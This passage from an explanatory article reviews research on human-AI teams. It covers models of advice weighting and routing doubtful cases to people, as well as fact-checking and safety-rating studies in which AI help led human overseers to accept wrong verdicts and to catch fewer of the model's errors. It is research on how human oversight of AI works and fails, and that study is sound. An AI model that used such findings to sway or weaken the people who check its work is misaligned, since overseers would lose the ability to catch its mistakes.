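| 90% | AI below 74% | AI 74–77% accurate | AI above 77% |

In line with these three columns, Kong and colleagues advise organisations to withhold the AI's advice if the AI is too weak, show it if the AI's strength is in a middle range, and let the AI decide alone once it is strong enough. The more the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's, the narrower the middle range becomes.

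MIT's press release, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (WebWire), overstates the danger described in the paper. It says that with high overlap and strong correlation neglect, the team will do worse than either partner alone, and that a more capable AI worsens the problem. In the paper's model, the team never does worse than both partners, and it does worse than the unaided person only if the AI is less accurate than the person.

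A better AI can lower the team's accuracy, but only over a limited range. With 90% overlap, as the AI's accuracy rises from 50% to 65%, the team's falls from 76.0% to 75.1%. The team's accuracy then rises again, passing 76% when the AI reaches 74%. As long as people take the advice at no more than face value, double-counting lowers their accuracy by at most about 1.5 percentage points compared with working unaided. When the AI is much better than the person, the loss is instead that the team is less accurate than the AI alone.

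The model also shows how distrust can protect people. If the doctor in the example gave the AI's report only a quarter of its face value, the doctor would estimate a 44% chance of a fracture and still make the correct diagnosis. But the same distrust makes people underuse advice that contains new evidence, so the AI alone starts to outperform the team sooner. The press release therefore suggests warning people about the AI where correlation neglect is strong and encouraging them to use it where neglect is weak. To follow this advice, an organisation would first have to measure how people and the AI perform separately and together on cases with known answers.

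### People who gave advice too little weight

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an existing data set in which crowdworkers answered exam questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The analysis covers 2,199 answers from 315 people, who answered alone and then saw a response from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b.

The AI's help raised accuracy from 61% to 82%, so there was no sign of the harm that is possible under the model. People with GPT-4o scored 85.1%, significantly less than the 88.4% GPT-4o scored alone. People with Llama scored 79.5%, and Llama alone scored 78.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. People responded to the two AIs in much the same way, and they gained more from GPT-4o almost entirely because it was more accurate.

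The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. It was about 20% in mathematics, where people and AIs may use the same procedures, and close to zero in moral reasoning. A second method gave much higher estimates and reversed the order, with 48% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama. But people put so little weight on the advice that the model would predict harm only if the overlap reached 86%, far above even these estimates. The data also rule out complete correlation neglect, in which people ignore the overlap entirely, but can't be used to measure how much people allowed for it.

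The clearest result is that people relied too little on the AI, giving its advice a little over a quarter of the ideal weight under the model. That comparison is harsh because the researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it answered the same question correctly in up to 50 attempts. Participants saw only one response and could not know that the AI would have been right nearly every time. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from missing information instead of distrust.

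Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that settled disagreements using the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the participants, and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. Always following GPT-4o would have been slightly more accurate than the rule. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the participants, who could read the AI's answer and judge whether it made sense.

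Radiology offers better evidence that repeated information can do harm. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, researchers described giving radiologists predictions from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists' accuracy did not improve on average. Compared with working without the AI, they did better when it was confident and worse when it was uncertain. The researchers found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also had a second, subtler bias. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the MIT model, cites research on radiologists as evidence of correlation neglect. The harm on uncertain cases fits the model if the AI was less accurate than the radiologists on those cases, even though it was more accurate overall.

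### What advice is worth to someone who already knows something

Amin and colleagues divide the effect of advice into two parts:

benefit = value of the AI's new information − cost of using it badly

The first part depends on what the person already knows, so knowing the AI's accuracy isn't enough to determine it. Their example is a disease so rare that neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI's is strong enough on its own to justify treatment. Suppose one patient in 100 has the disease, each set of evidence multiplies the odds by 10, and treatment is worthwhile above a 30% chance. Either set alone raises the chance to about 9%, which is too low to justify treatment. If the two sets are independent, together they raise it to about 50%. The AI's information is therefore useless on its own but valuable to a doctor who has different information. But even a highly accurate AI can be useless to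 a doctor who already has all of its information.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, tested this idea with two AIs that were about equally accurate. They asked 421 people to guess the prices of 12 houses from six facts about each, and then to revise their guesses after seeing an AI's estimate. The researchers labelled two of the facts, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so participants could make little use of them. One AI used all six facts, with some noise added to lower its accuracy. The other used only the four that people could understand.

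The AI with information that people lacked reduced their average error by 6.24 percentage points, and the other AI reduced it by 5.96. This difference is in the expected direction but very small. The type of explanation made a larger difference. When the first AI's estimates came with highlights on the facts that gave it information people usually missed, the error fell by 6.94 points, compared with 5.88 for a standard explanation that showed only how each fact had moved the estimate. The researchers had built the missing information into the task, so the experiment shows that the approach can work but not how often real AIs and users differ in this way. The gains are relative to the same people working alone, so they do not establish complementary performance.

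The same paper reanalysed judgements from more than 5,000 people who tried to spot deepfakes, which are videos altered or generated by AI. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their final judgements contained only about 30%, so they failed to use much of the information the AI gave them.

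### Comparing a team with an ideal user

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, from the same research group, helps explain why a team falls short. It compares the team with an ideal user who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's advice, and knows how often each is right in such cases. This ideal user can still choose wrongly, unlike the perfect chooser assumed by oracle accuracy, who always knows which answer is right.

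The earlier example of 100 questions illustrates the method. The AI is right on 80 and disagrees with the person on 31. Suppose visible features of the questions divide these disagreements into two groups.

| Kind of disagreement | AI right | Person right |
|---|---:|---:|
| 21 questions that favour the AI | 16 | 5 |
| 10 questions that favour the person | 2 | 8 |

The ideal user follows the AI on the first group and the person on the second, and scores 62 + 16 + 8 = 86. That is six more correct answers than the AI gets alone, and the most a team could gain by choosing between the two partners with this information.

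Now suppose the real team follows the AI in 26 of the disagreements and scores 81. It has achieved complementary performance but gained only one of the six available answers. To see where the others went, the framework asks how an ideal user would score if forced to follow the AI equally often. This user would follow it on all 21 questions in the first group and five in the second, and would score 83 on average. The shortfall of five then splits in two:

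loss from following the AI at the wrong rate = 86 − 83 = 3
loss from choosing the wrong cases = 83 − 81 = 2

The paper calls these reliance loss and discrimination loss, and they need different remedies. A team with a large reliance loss might benefit from learning how accurate the AI is overall, while a team with a large discrimination loss needs help recognising which advice to doubt.

By this method, the teams answering LSAT questions in the 2021 experiment captured only a small part of the gain available to an ideal user, although they had achieved complementary performance. People followed the AI somewhat too often, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. A general warning against over-reliance would therefore have recovered few correct answers, even if it had made people follow the AI at the ideal rate. Explanations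 did not significantly reduce the loss from either source.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on how capable the ideal user is assumed to be. Every LSAT question has its own text, so an ideal user fitted to the experiment's data can in effect memorise the right answer to each, which no real person could do. The researchers repeated the analysis with an ideal user who could learn only from groups of similar cases and reached the same conclusions.

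The framework also shows when people can add little to the AI's performance. In the study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would barely have improved on it. A third reanalysis covers an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested. People who answered before seeing the AI's prediction followed it at a rate closer to the ideal, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Answering first may thus reduce the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, without reducing the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

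In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues propose three steps for valuing explanations by the decisions they improve. Researchers should first estimate how much an ideal user could gain from the information in each case. They should then measure how much of that gain people already achieve without the explanation, and finally test whether the explanation helps with the rest.

The second step showed that, with one exception, the explanations for the beer and book reviews contained almost nothing that people's decisions did not already reflect. Highlighting "wonderful aroma" for someone who is reading the same review repeats what they already know. Guo and colleagues made this check after the experiment, but they conclude that a check of this kind beforehand would have predicted the result. On the hotel reviews, by contrast, people without explanations had captured only about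 a fifth of the available value, so an explanation could add much more.

They also disagree with Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation must let people verify the answer. An explanation that reveals little about the answer can still help if it leads people to make better use of other information. For example, a warning that the AI is unreliable on a certain kind of case doesn't let a doctor verify the answer, but it may lead the doctor to rely on the examination.

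### Diagnoses with different errors

If two opinions rest on separate evidence, it is correct to multiply their odds. When a doctor and an AI each start from even odds and independently reach 75%, the chance that they are right is 90%. Combining opinions works in this case because one partner is often right where the other is wrong.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They analysed more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases with known answers, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Medical professionals made some of the diagnoses and five AI models made the others. The researchers then simulated groups of people, groups of AIs and mixed groups, and compared the accuracy of their combined diagnoses.

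Groups of AIs outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians on average, but adding a person to a group of AIs still improved the result substantially, as did adding a single AI to a group of people. Mixed groups with several of each were the most accurate. People often got the diagnosis right when the AIs failed, and the AIs often got it right when people failed.

A simple calculation shows why different errors matter so much. Suppose three diagnosticians are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and decide by majority vote. If they always make the same mistakes, the group is also right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, its accuracy is

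0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

Mixed groups can have a larger advantage when there are many possible answers, because members who make mistakes independently rarely give the same wrong diagnosis. That may be why the study found the benefit particularly in open-ended diagnosis.

Nobody in these simulated groups saw anyone else's answer, so nobody could anchor on it, count it twice or reject it out of overconfidence. The study therefore measures how much a good method of combining answers can gain, not whether a doctor who receives an AI's advice would gain as much. The deepfake results suggest that much of the gain could be lost when a person has to weigh the AI's advice. Working together could also make the errors more alike, as happened with a group of safety raters at Google DeepMind.

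The researchers also caution that the study used written cases, not patients, and that a correct diagnosis does not guarantee the right treatment. The study is from June 2025, and people may have less to add to the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Training an AI for the team's results

Developers usually train an AI to be as accurate as possible by itself. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal et al.) proposes training it to improve the team's decisions instead. The paper considers a person who either accepts the AI's recommendation or solves the case alone, which takes effort. Making the AI more accurate on cases that this person will solve alone anyway doesn't help the team.

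Suppose, for example, that a person is right 80% of the time on every kind of case and can choose between two AIs. The first is right on 90 of 100 cases, but its errors are impossible to predict, so the person's best policy is to accept everything and score 90. The second is right on only 85. However, it is right on all of 60 cases that the person can recognise, and on 25 of the other 40. The person accepts its advice on the 60 and solves the rest alone:

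60 + 0.8 × 40 = 92

The less accurate AI makes the better team because the person knows when to use it. In Kong and colleagues' model, if two AIs are equally accurate, the team does better with the one whose evidence overlaps less with the person's, so developers should train AIs on what people tend to miss.

The evidence for such training is encouraging but mostly indirect. Bansal and the other researchers found that training the AI for the team increased the expected value of the team's decisions on several data sets, but they calculated this value from assumptions about how people would behave. Synced (2020) describes a similar proposal, *Learning to Complement Humans* by Bryan Wilder and researchers at Microsoft, for systems in which the machine does part of the work. These systems avoid the problem of judging advice because they divide the work instead of asking a person to check every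 answer.

The house-price experiment comes closer to a test with real users, since it compared AIs that were about equally accurate but differed in what they could add to people's knowledge. But the researchers chose each AI's inputs by hand and trained neither AI to improve the team's results. The gain was also only about 0.3 percentage points. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues trained software to make people's decisions more accurate, but it only chose which kind of help to show and didn't change the advice itself. A direct test would be to train two AIs on the same data, one for its own accuracy and one for the team's, and randomly assign half of the users to each.

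## Google DeepMind's fact-checkers: showing evidence without a verdict

Developers can also improve a team's results without retraining its AI by choosing which cases people judge and how much of the AI's work they see. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tried both at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025).

The task was to check facts in a chatbot's answers. Companies use people's ratings of such answers to train and evaluate their models, but the answers become harder to rate as they grow more complex. In a December 2024 post, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues had proposed two remedies, giving raters an AI assistant and combining ratings that people and an AI had made separately. Both are forms of what the group calls *amplified oversight*, the use of AI to help people supervise AI systems, including systems that surpass humans.

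The test set had 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a typical example from the paper, an answer explains why some lakes are green, and the rater has to check the statement that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three specially trained raters labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct. The participants in the experiments were crowdworkers whom the researchers had screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. They could search the web, and they scored nothing if they said they couldn't confidently assess a sentence.

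### How the AI checks a sentence

The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on fact-checks that people had written out step by step. For each sentence, the resulting AI rater does the following:

1. It splits the sentence into separate claims. For example, "strawberries are a good source of vitamin C" implies that they contain the vitamin and that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs.
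2. It searches the web for sources that support or contradict each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations. A program confirms that they match the search results word for word.
4. It gives a short reason and a verdict for each claim, citing the quotations.
5. It calls the sentence accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

A language model can reach different verdicts when it repeats the same task. The researchers therefore ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs that broke the required format, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the size of the majority became its confidence:

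confidence = valid runs that gave the most common verdict ÷ all valid runs

If the AI judges a sentence accurate in 20 of 33 runs, for instance, its answer is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. With only two possible verdicts, confidence can't fall below 0.5. This method measures how consistently the AI reaches an answer, so it can't detect a mistake that the AI makes every time. On these sentences, however, the confidence was fairly well calibrated.

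The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. In the first wave of the experiment, 475 people rated all the sentences without help, and their individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence received about 5.5 ratings, and taking the majority raised human accuracy to 80.6%. (An appendix to the paper gives 84.7%, which is still below the AI.)

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

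When the AI's confidence was low, its accuracy fell more sharply than people's did. The researchers therefore used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and the human majority otherwise. This rule sent 280 sentences to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The gain over the whole set was

(280 ÷ 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points

which raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct answers. The combination beat both partners, so it achieved complementary performance, although the human partner here was a vote among several people.

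The rule worked because it picked out sentences the AI often got wrong. Based on these figures, the 280 sentences made up 15% of the set but contained nearly half of the AI's errors. On the other 1,638, the AI was right about 92% of the time, so people had little chance of improving on it. When people rated every sentence, they did not score higher than the AI, even with its assistance.

At the first wave's average speed of about 25 sentences an hour, rating the 280 sentences 5.5 times each takes around 61 hours, or two hours for each additional correct answer. A company might accept that for labels it will use to evaluate a model, but not for checking everyday answers.

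The researchers also chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated. But other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI, and 0.62 also worked when a later wave of raters judged the sentences.

Routing by confidence grew out of older work on systems that can decline to answer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 1970 paper by Chow on the trade-off between making errors and rejecting cases. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed *learning to defer*, in which a model learns when to leave a decision to someone else. Mozannar and Sontag, as *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) recounts, later treated making predictions and deciding when to defer as one problem to be learned together. An ideal rule would send a case to a person whenever

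P(person right on this case) > P(AI right on this case)

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) calls a confidence threshold perhaps the simplest approach, but a threshold estimates only the right-hand side. It works if people do better than the AI on the cases where the AI is unsure, but those cases may be even harder for people.

That failure occurred in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by another group that Jain led. The study tested routing with GPT-5-mini on questions that included graduate-level science, long texts and detecting deception. The best routing rule raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. On the questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and people only 28.4%, because low confidence mostly identified questions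 that were hard for everyone. On 8.9% of all questions, people were right and the AI was wrong, but the AI's confidence did little to identify those questions.

Routing also assumes that people judge the cases they receive as well as they would if no AI were involved. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found that the way a system told people it was deferring to them affected their accuracy. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, asked 259 clinicians to treat hypothetical patients with acute respiratory failure. When the AI announced that it was deferring on a diagnosis, clinicians withheld needed treatment more often than when they worked without AI. Some may have taken the deferral as a sign that nothing was wrong. The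 89.3% from the first wave at Google DeepMind does not reflect such effects, because people rated every sentence and the researchers applied the routing rule afterwards.

### Ten ways of showing the AI's work

The AI was less accurate than people on the 280 doubtful sentences, so its help could easily have made them worse. To find out, the researchers set up ten groups with an average of 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and eight saw different selections from the AI's output:

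- *Search results* were the AI's queries, with links and short extracts from the pages it found.
- *Evidence* was the list of quotations that the AI had picked out, which always appeared together with the search results.
- *Reasons* were the claims in the sentence and an explanation of whether each was accurate.
- *Verdicts* were the AI's ratings of the sentence and of any claims listed.
- *Confidence* was a label such as "low", with a percentage.

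The tenth group saw a debate made up of two full outputs, one with the case that the sentence was accurate and one with the case that it was inaccurate. Everyone who had help also saw warnings that the help could be misleading.

The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences. The paper gives a full breakdown for only some of the groups, and the 45% figure is calculated from the other figures in its row.

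| Shown to raters | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | – | – | 68.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The above with reasons and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Debate | – | – | 64.9% |

(One caption in the paper puts unaided accuracy at 69.3%, but the breakdown fits 67.3%: 0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5 = 67.4.)

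Only search results with evidence improved accuracy significantly. People who saw them gained eight points on sentences where the AI's verdict was right. Where it was wrong, they did about as well as unaided people, with a difference of 2.5 points that could be chance. Most designs described so far raised accuracy in one of these situations and lowered it in the other.

These raters never saw the AI's verdict, so they had no advice to accept or reject. Also, if an AI reaches a wrong verdict from good sources, a careful reader of the same quotations may still reach the right one. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that help is useful when it lets people verify an answer. One-sided quotations could mislead people, but the results show no sign that they did.

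Even people who can see a verdict may prefer the evidence. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants said they had based 67.8% of their decisions on the evidence and 41.1% on the AI's verdict.

The case for evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the researchers compared nine kinds of help with working unaided. Even if none of the nine had any effect, there would be a chance of up to about 19% that at least one would differ from the unaided group as clearly as evidence did. Evidence also wasn't significantly better than search results alone, so the quotations may not have caused the improvement.

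Another experiment offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. With the bonus, raters who saw evidence scored 72.4% and unaided raters scored 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups also worked a week apart.

Every kind of help slowed people down. Those who saw only search results took the longest, perhaps because they had to find the useful passages themselves. Showing people evidence also slowed them considerably.

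### Why verdicts with reasons misled people

People who saw both the AI's reasons and its verdicts were the most accurate when the AI was right and among the least accurate when it was wrong. On sentences the AI got wrong, people without AI help were right 61.5% of the time, compared with about 45% for people who saw both. The latter could have searched the web and found the error, but many apparently accepted the AI's case instead.

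How the software chose what to display may have contributed. From the runs that agreed with the majority verdict, it showed the one that scored highest on a model of human preferences. When the majority was wrong, raters saw the most appealing argument for a wrong answer. On these 280 sentences, at least 38% of the valid runs had reached the opposite verdict, but raters saw none of the reasoning from those runs.

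Showing the AI's low confidence did not solve the problem. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict and confidence still did significantly worse than unaided people, whether or not they also saw its reasons. People who saw a verdict alone, or reasons without a verdict, also did worse than unaided people in these cases, but the difference was not significant.

The bonus also did not reduce over-reliance on reasoned verdicts, although a larger bonus had reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. On the sentences the AI got wrong, the bonus did raise unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. It may have made people try harder, but effort alone did not keep them from being persuaded by wrong arguments.

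An earlier experiment found much the same pattern. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be deceptive. The experiment used the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, which was right about 78% of the claims.

| Shown to participants | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
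| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation and answer | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

As in the Google DeepMind study, source passages helped people when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, whereas explanations that came with an answer did great harm when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), but people took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and one minute with explanations. Each group had only 16 people, but the results were similar in two experiments with different models and claims, which makes it more likely that the difference between evidence and reasoned verdicts is real.

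As with Theta's answers, the best display depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose it is right about a share q of the sentences that people see, and that raters behave as they did on the 280 sentences. Their expected accuracy in per cent would then be

with evidence: 79.3q + 64.0(1 − q)
with evidence, reasons and verdicts: 86q + 45(1 − q)

Showing people evidence works better than showing them reasoned verdicts until q reaches about 74%. Once q passes about 76%, the AI alone is more accurate than people with either display, so reasoned verdicts would be the best choice only between those two values. Both values are rough, because people would probably do better on easier sentences. They still help explain why routing and evidence work well together. Routing leaves people with the sentences on which the AI's verdict is least reliable, and the AI's sources may still be useful for those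 sentences.

Jain and colleagues later tried varying the display with the AI's confidence, showing evidence for the sentences it was least certain about and fuller output for those with middling confidence. This was no more accurate than using a single display, as one would expect from the calculation.

### Why the debate had little effect

Showing people a debate, in which the AI argued for both answers, avoided over-reliance. On sentences where the AI's verdict was wrong, people who saw the debate did about as well as unaided people, but they also did no better where it was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, which was not significantly different from that of unaided people and significantly lower than the 73.3% of people who saw evidence.

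Raters may have ignored the debate, which contained twice as much text as any other display. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue for an answer it would normally reject. A poor argument for the wrong side can be useful if readers notice its flaws, but a fluent one leaves them with two plausible cases and no easy way to choose. For example, Si and colleagues describe how ChatGPT invented a ranking to support a false claim about a baseball manager, and some participants believed it.

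Participants in that experiment most often chose the side they found more convincing. When a single explanation was wrong, showing them arguments for both sides instead raised their accuracy from 35% to 56%, but when it was right, doing so lowered their accuracy from 87% to 73%. A debate may therefore be safer than one wrong argument, but neither experiment found it better than giving people the sources.

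### When raters improved with practice

The ten groups were too small to provide a reliable majority vote on each sentence, so the researchers ran the evidence display again with 264 people. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the rest raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%, the highest result in the study and significantly better than the 89.3% from routing with unaided people.

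That comparison does not isolate the effect of evidence, because the unaided ratings came from the first wave and the assisted ratings from a later one. By then, the researchers had reopened the task to everyone who had taken part before. Some of the later raters had more fact-checking experience and might have done better even without the evidence.

In a later wave, the researchers made the comparison fairer by launching four versions of the task at the same time, with an average of 471 people in each. One group worked unaided, one saw evidence, and two saw reasons and verdicts, one with confidence and one without. The table compares the main results with the earlier ones. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published totals after routing.

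| Wave and help | One rater, 280 sentences | Majority, 280 sentences | All 1,918 after routing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First wave, unaided | – | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| Ten groups, unaided | 67.3% | – | – |
| Ten groups, evidence | 73.3% | – | – |
| Repeat, evidence | 75.1% | 84.5% | 91.3% |
| Later wave, unaided | 74.1% | about 78% | 90.3% |
| Later wave, evidence | about 76% | about 80% | 90.5% |
| Later wave, full output | 70.0% | about 69% | 88.9% |

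Routing still beat the AI alone, whose accuracy remained 87.7%, but evidence no longer made a significant difference. Individual raters who saw evidence had improved only slightly since the ten-group experiment, while unaided raters had improved by almost seven points and nearly caught up. About half of the two-point advantage in the earlier comparison could therefore have come from better raters. The later wave also had fewer ratings per sentence, which makes a majority vote less accurate and may explain why the evidence group did not reach 91.3% again.

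Practised raters may have learned to find good sources themselves and so gained little new information from the AI's quotations. Jain and colleagues conclude that complementary performance is a "moving target" and that developers must keep adapting the help they give. But the researchers did not assign practice at random. Weaker raters may have dropped out between waves, and some raters may have judged the same sentences before, since every wave used the same set. Either would make unaided raters look better without any general gain in skill.

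The results therefore support routing more firmly than showing evidence. Routing with unaided people beat the AI in both the first and later waves, while evidence clearly helped only in the ten-group experiment. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested other kinds of help on safety tasks in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* and call evidence-focused help a promising starting point. That is reasonable for inexperienced raters, but a developer would need to check that the help still works after they have had some practice.

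The AI's full output now made raters less accurate. Those who saw its reasons, verdicts and confidence were right on 70.0% of the doubtful sentences, significantly less than the 74.1% for unaided raters. When the confidence was hidden, the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance. Following a wrong verdict lowered better raters' accuracy more, because they were more likely to have found the right answer themselves.

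Taking a majority vote raised unaided raters' accuracy on these sentences from 74.1% to about 78%. But among raters who saw the full output, the majority was no more accurate than the average rater, probably because many of them had accepted the same wrong verdicts.

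## Safety raters whose errors came to resemble the model's

AI developers rely on people to judge model outputs, and use these judgements to train models and catch harmful behaviour. In a study from October 2026, Shi and colleagues tested whether help from an AI makes people better at this work. Sampura Research, a nonprofit that Jain co-founded after leaving Google DeepMind, led the study. One of the study's senior authors works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

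*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, explains that AI systems are hard to supervise because they act quickly, on a large scale and in ways people can't easily inspect, and because they can solve expert-level problems yet fail in unintuitive ways.

The study used 3,957 questions from eight data sets. They included factual and cultural questions, reasoning puzzles, choices between two replies to a user, and judgements about whether an AI's behaviour was biased, deceptive or unsafe. The raters were 416 crowdworkers, who gave 35,613 judgements. Each question received three judgements without help and three with each of two kinds of help. The most common of the three answers counted as the human answer, so the human partner was a group rather than one person.

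### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues compared these committees with two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They define the *opportunity* as the share of questions that only the people got right, where choosing the human answer would correct an AI error. The *risk* is the share that only the AI got right, where choosing the human answer would introduce an error. The table shows how unaided committees compared with Sonnet.

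| Who had the right answer | Share of questions |
|---|---:|
| Both | 49.8% |
| Only the people (opportunity) | 12.7% |
| Only Sonnet (risk) | 15.5% |
| Neither | 22.0% |

The people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. An ideal chooser would have scored 78.0%. These totals come from adding up the rows:

people = both + opportunity
AI = both + risk
oracle = both + opportunity + risk

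Subtracting the second line from the third shows that the oracle beats the AI by the opportunity. Subtracting the first line shows that it beats the people by the risk. The better partner is the one closer to the oracle, so

oracle's gain over the better partner = min(opportunity, risk)

Here the gain is 12.7 percentage points.

An ideal chooser would have been more accurate choosing between a person and a model than between the two models. On the 3,163 test questions, it would have scored 74.9% with Sonnet and Gemini, 78.1% with unaided people and Gemini, and 79.1% with unaided people and Sonnet. Although people were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall, they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight data sets.

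The opportunity is probably smaller in most other work, because the researchers looked for tasks where both partners make mistakes. They required a screening model to score below 70%, and they rejected some tests of AI monitoring because the model already scored above 95%.

Capturing some of the opportunity may not require people. On the cultural questions, raters marked each of four statements true or false, and nearly all the questions had exactly one true statement. When Sonnet marked more than one as true and people disagreed with it, people were right on 96 questions and Sonnet on 23. Those 96 questions make up about a fifth of the total opportunity. Telling Sonnet that most questions have one true statement might have corrected many of its answers to them.

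### Candidate answers and subtasks

Both kinds of help adapted methods from the earlier study by Xu and colleagues. In that study, people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, each with a short explanation. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. They gained 17.4 points when the model's own answer was right, but only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. They also tended to choose the first suggestion over the second, even when the second was correct.

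Shi and colleagues therefore showed raters up to three candidate answers in random order and hid the model's confidence. Sonnet wrote the candidates and a short rationale for each. Seeing several options might help a rater notice that the leading one is wrong.

The other method used Gemini to split a question into parts, so that people could concentrate on the uncertain ones:

1. Gemini states the aim of the task and divides it into subtasks.
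2. It answers each subtask several times and uses the agreement between its answers as a measure of confidence.
3. The rater sees the confident answers already filled in, can edit them, and answers the remaining subtasks.
4. Gemini either splits unresolved subtasks further or combines the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

In the study by Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of this method had not helped people detect deception at all. Its subtasks covered the topic of a conversation but not whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. In the new version, Gemini had to explain how each subtask related to the aim.

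### Fewer corrections behind a steady average

Neither kind of help changed overall accuracy much. The table separates the questions that each model got right on its own from those it got wrong. Numbers marked "about" are calculated from published figures.

| Help given to raters | All questions | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | about 76% | 36.7% |
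| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | about 84% | 20.6% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | about 78% | 36.2% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | about 89% | 21.8% |

With either kind of help, people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. The loss hardly shows in the average because the models were right on almost two thirds of the questions, and people did better on those. The changes in overall accuracy were

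candidates: 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = −0.8 points
subtasks: 0.634 × 11.5 − 0.366 × 14.4 = +2.0 points

By the same arithmetic, candidate answers reduced the opportunity from 12.7% of all questions to about 7%. The share that both the people and Sonnet got wrong rose from 22% to between 27% and 28%. A chooser who always picked the correct answer when either had it would therefore have scored about 72% with candidate answers, down from 78% when people worked unaided.

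The raters who used subtasks achieved complementary performance by a small margin, scoring 64.5% compared with about 63.4% for Gemini and 62.5% for unaided people. But they would have been worse than unaided people at checking Gemini's work, because they caught fewer of its errors. A team that makes final decisions can gain as much from people accepting right answers as from people rejecting wrong ones. When people are included to catch the AI's errors, their accuracy on those errors matters more.

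The averages also combine very different tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, while candidate answers lowered it by 26 points on factual questions. In one data set, raters judged whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse it. Committees without help refused 89.7% of the unsafe plans described in detail, compared with 81.2% for committees given candidate answers and 84.9% for committees given subtasks. Raters with help did better on safe plans, but approving a dangerous plan usually does more harm than refusing a safe one.

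### Why raters missed correct alternatives

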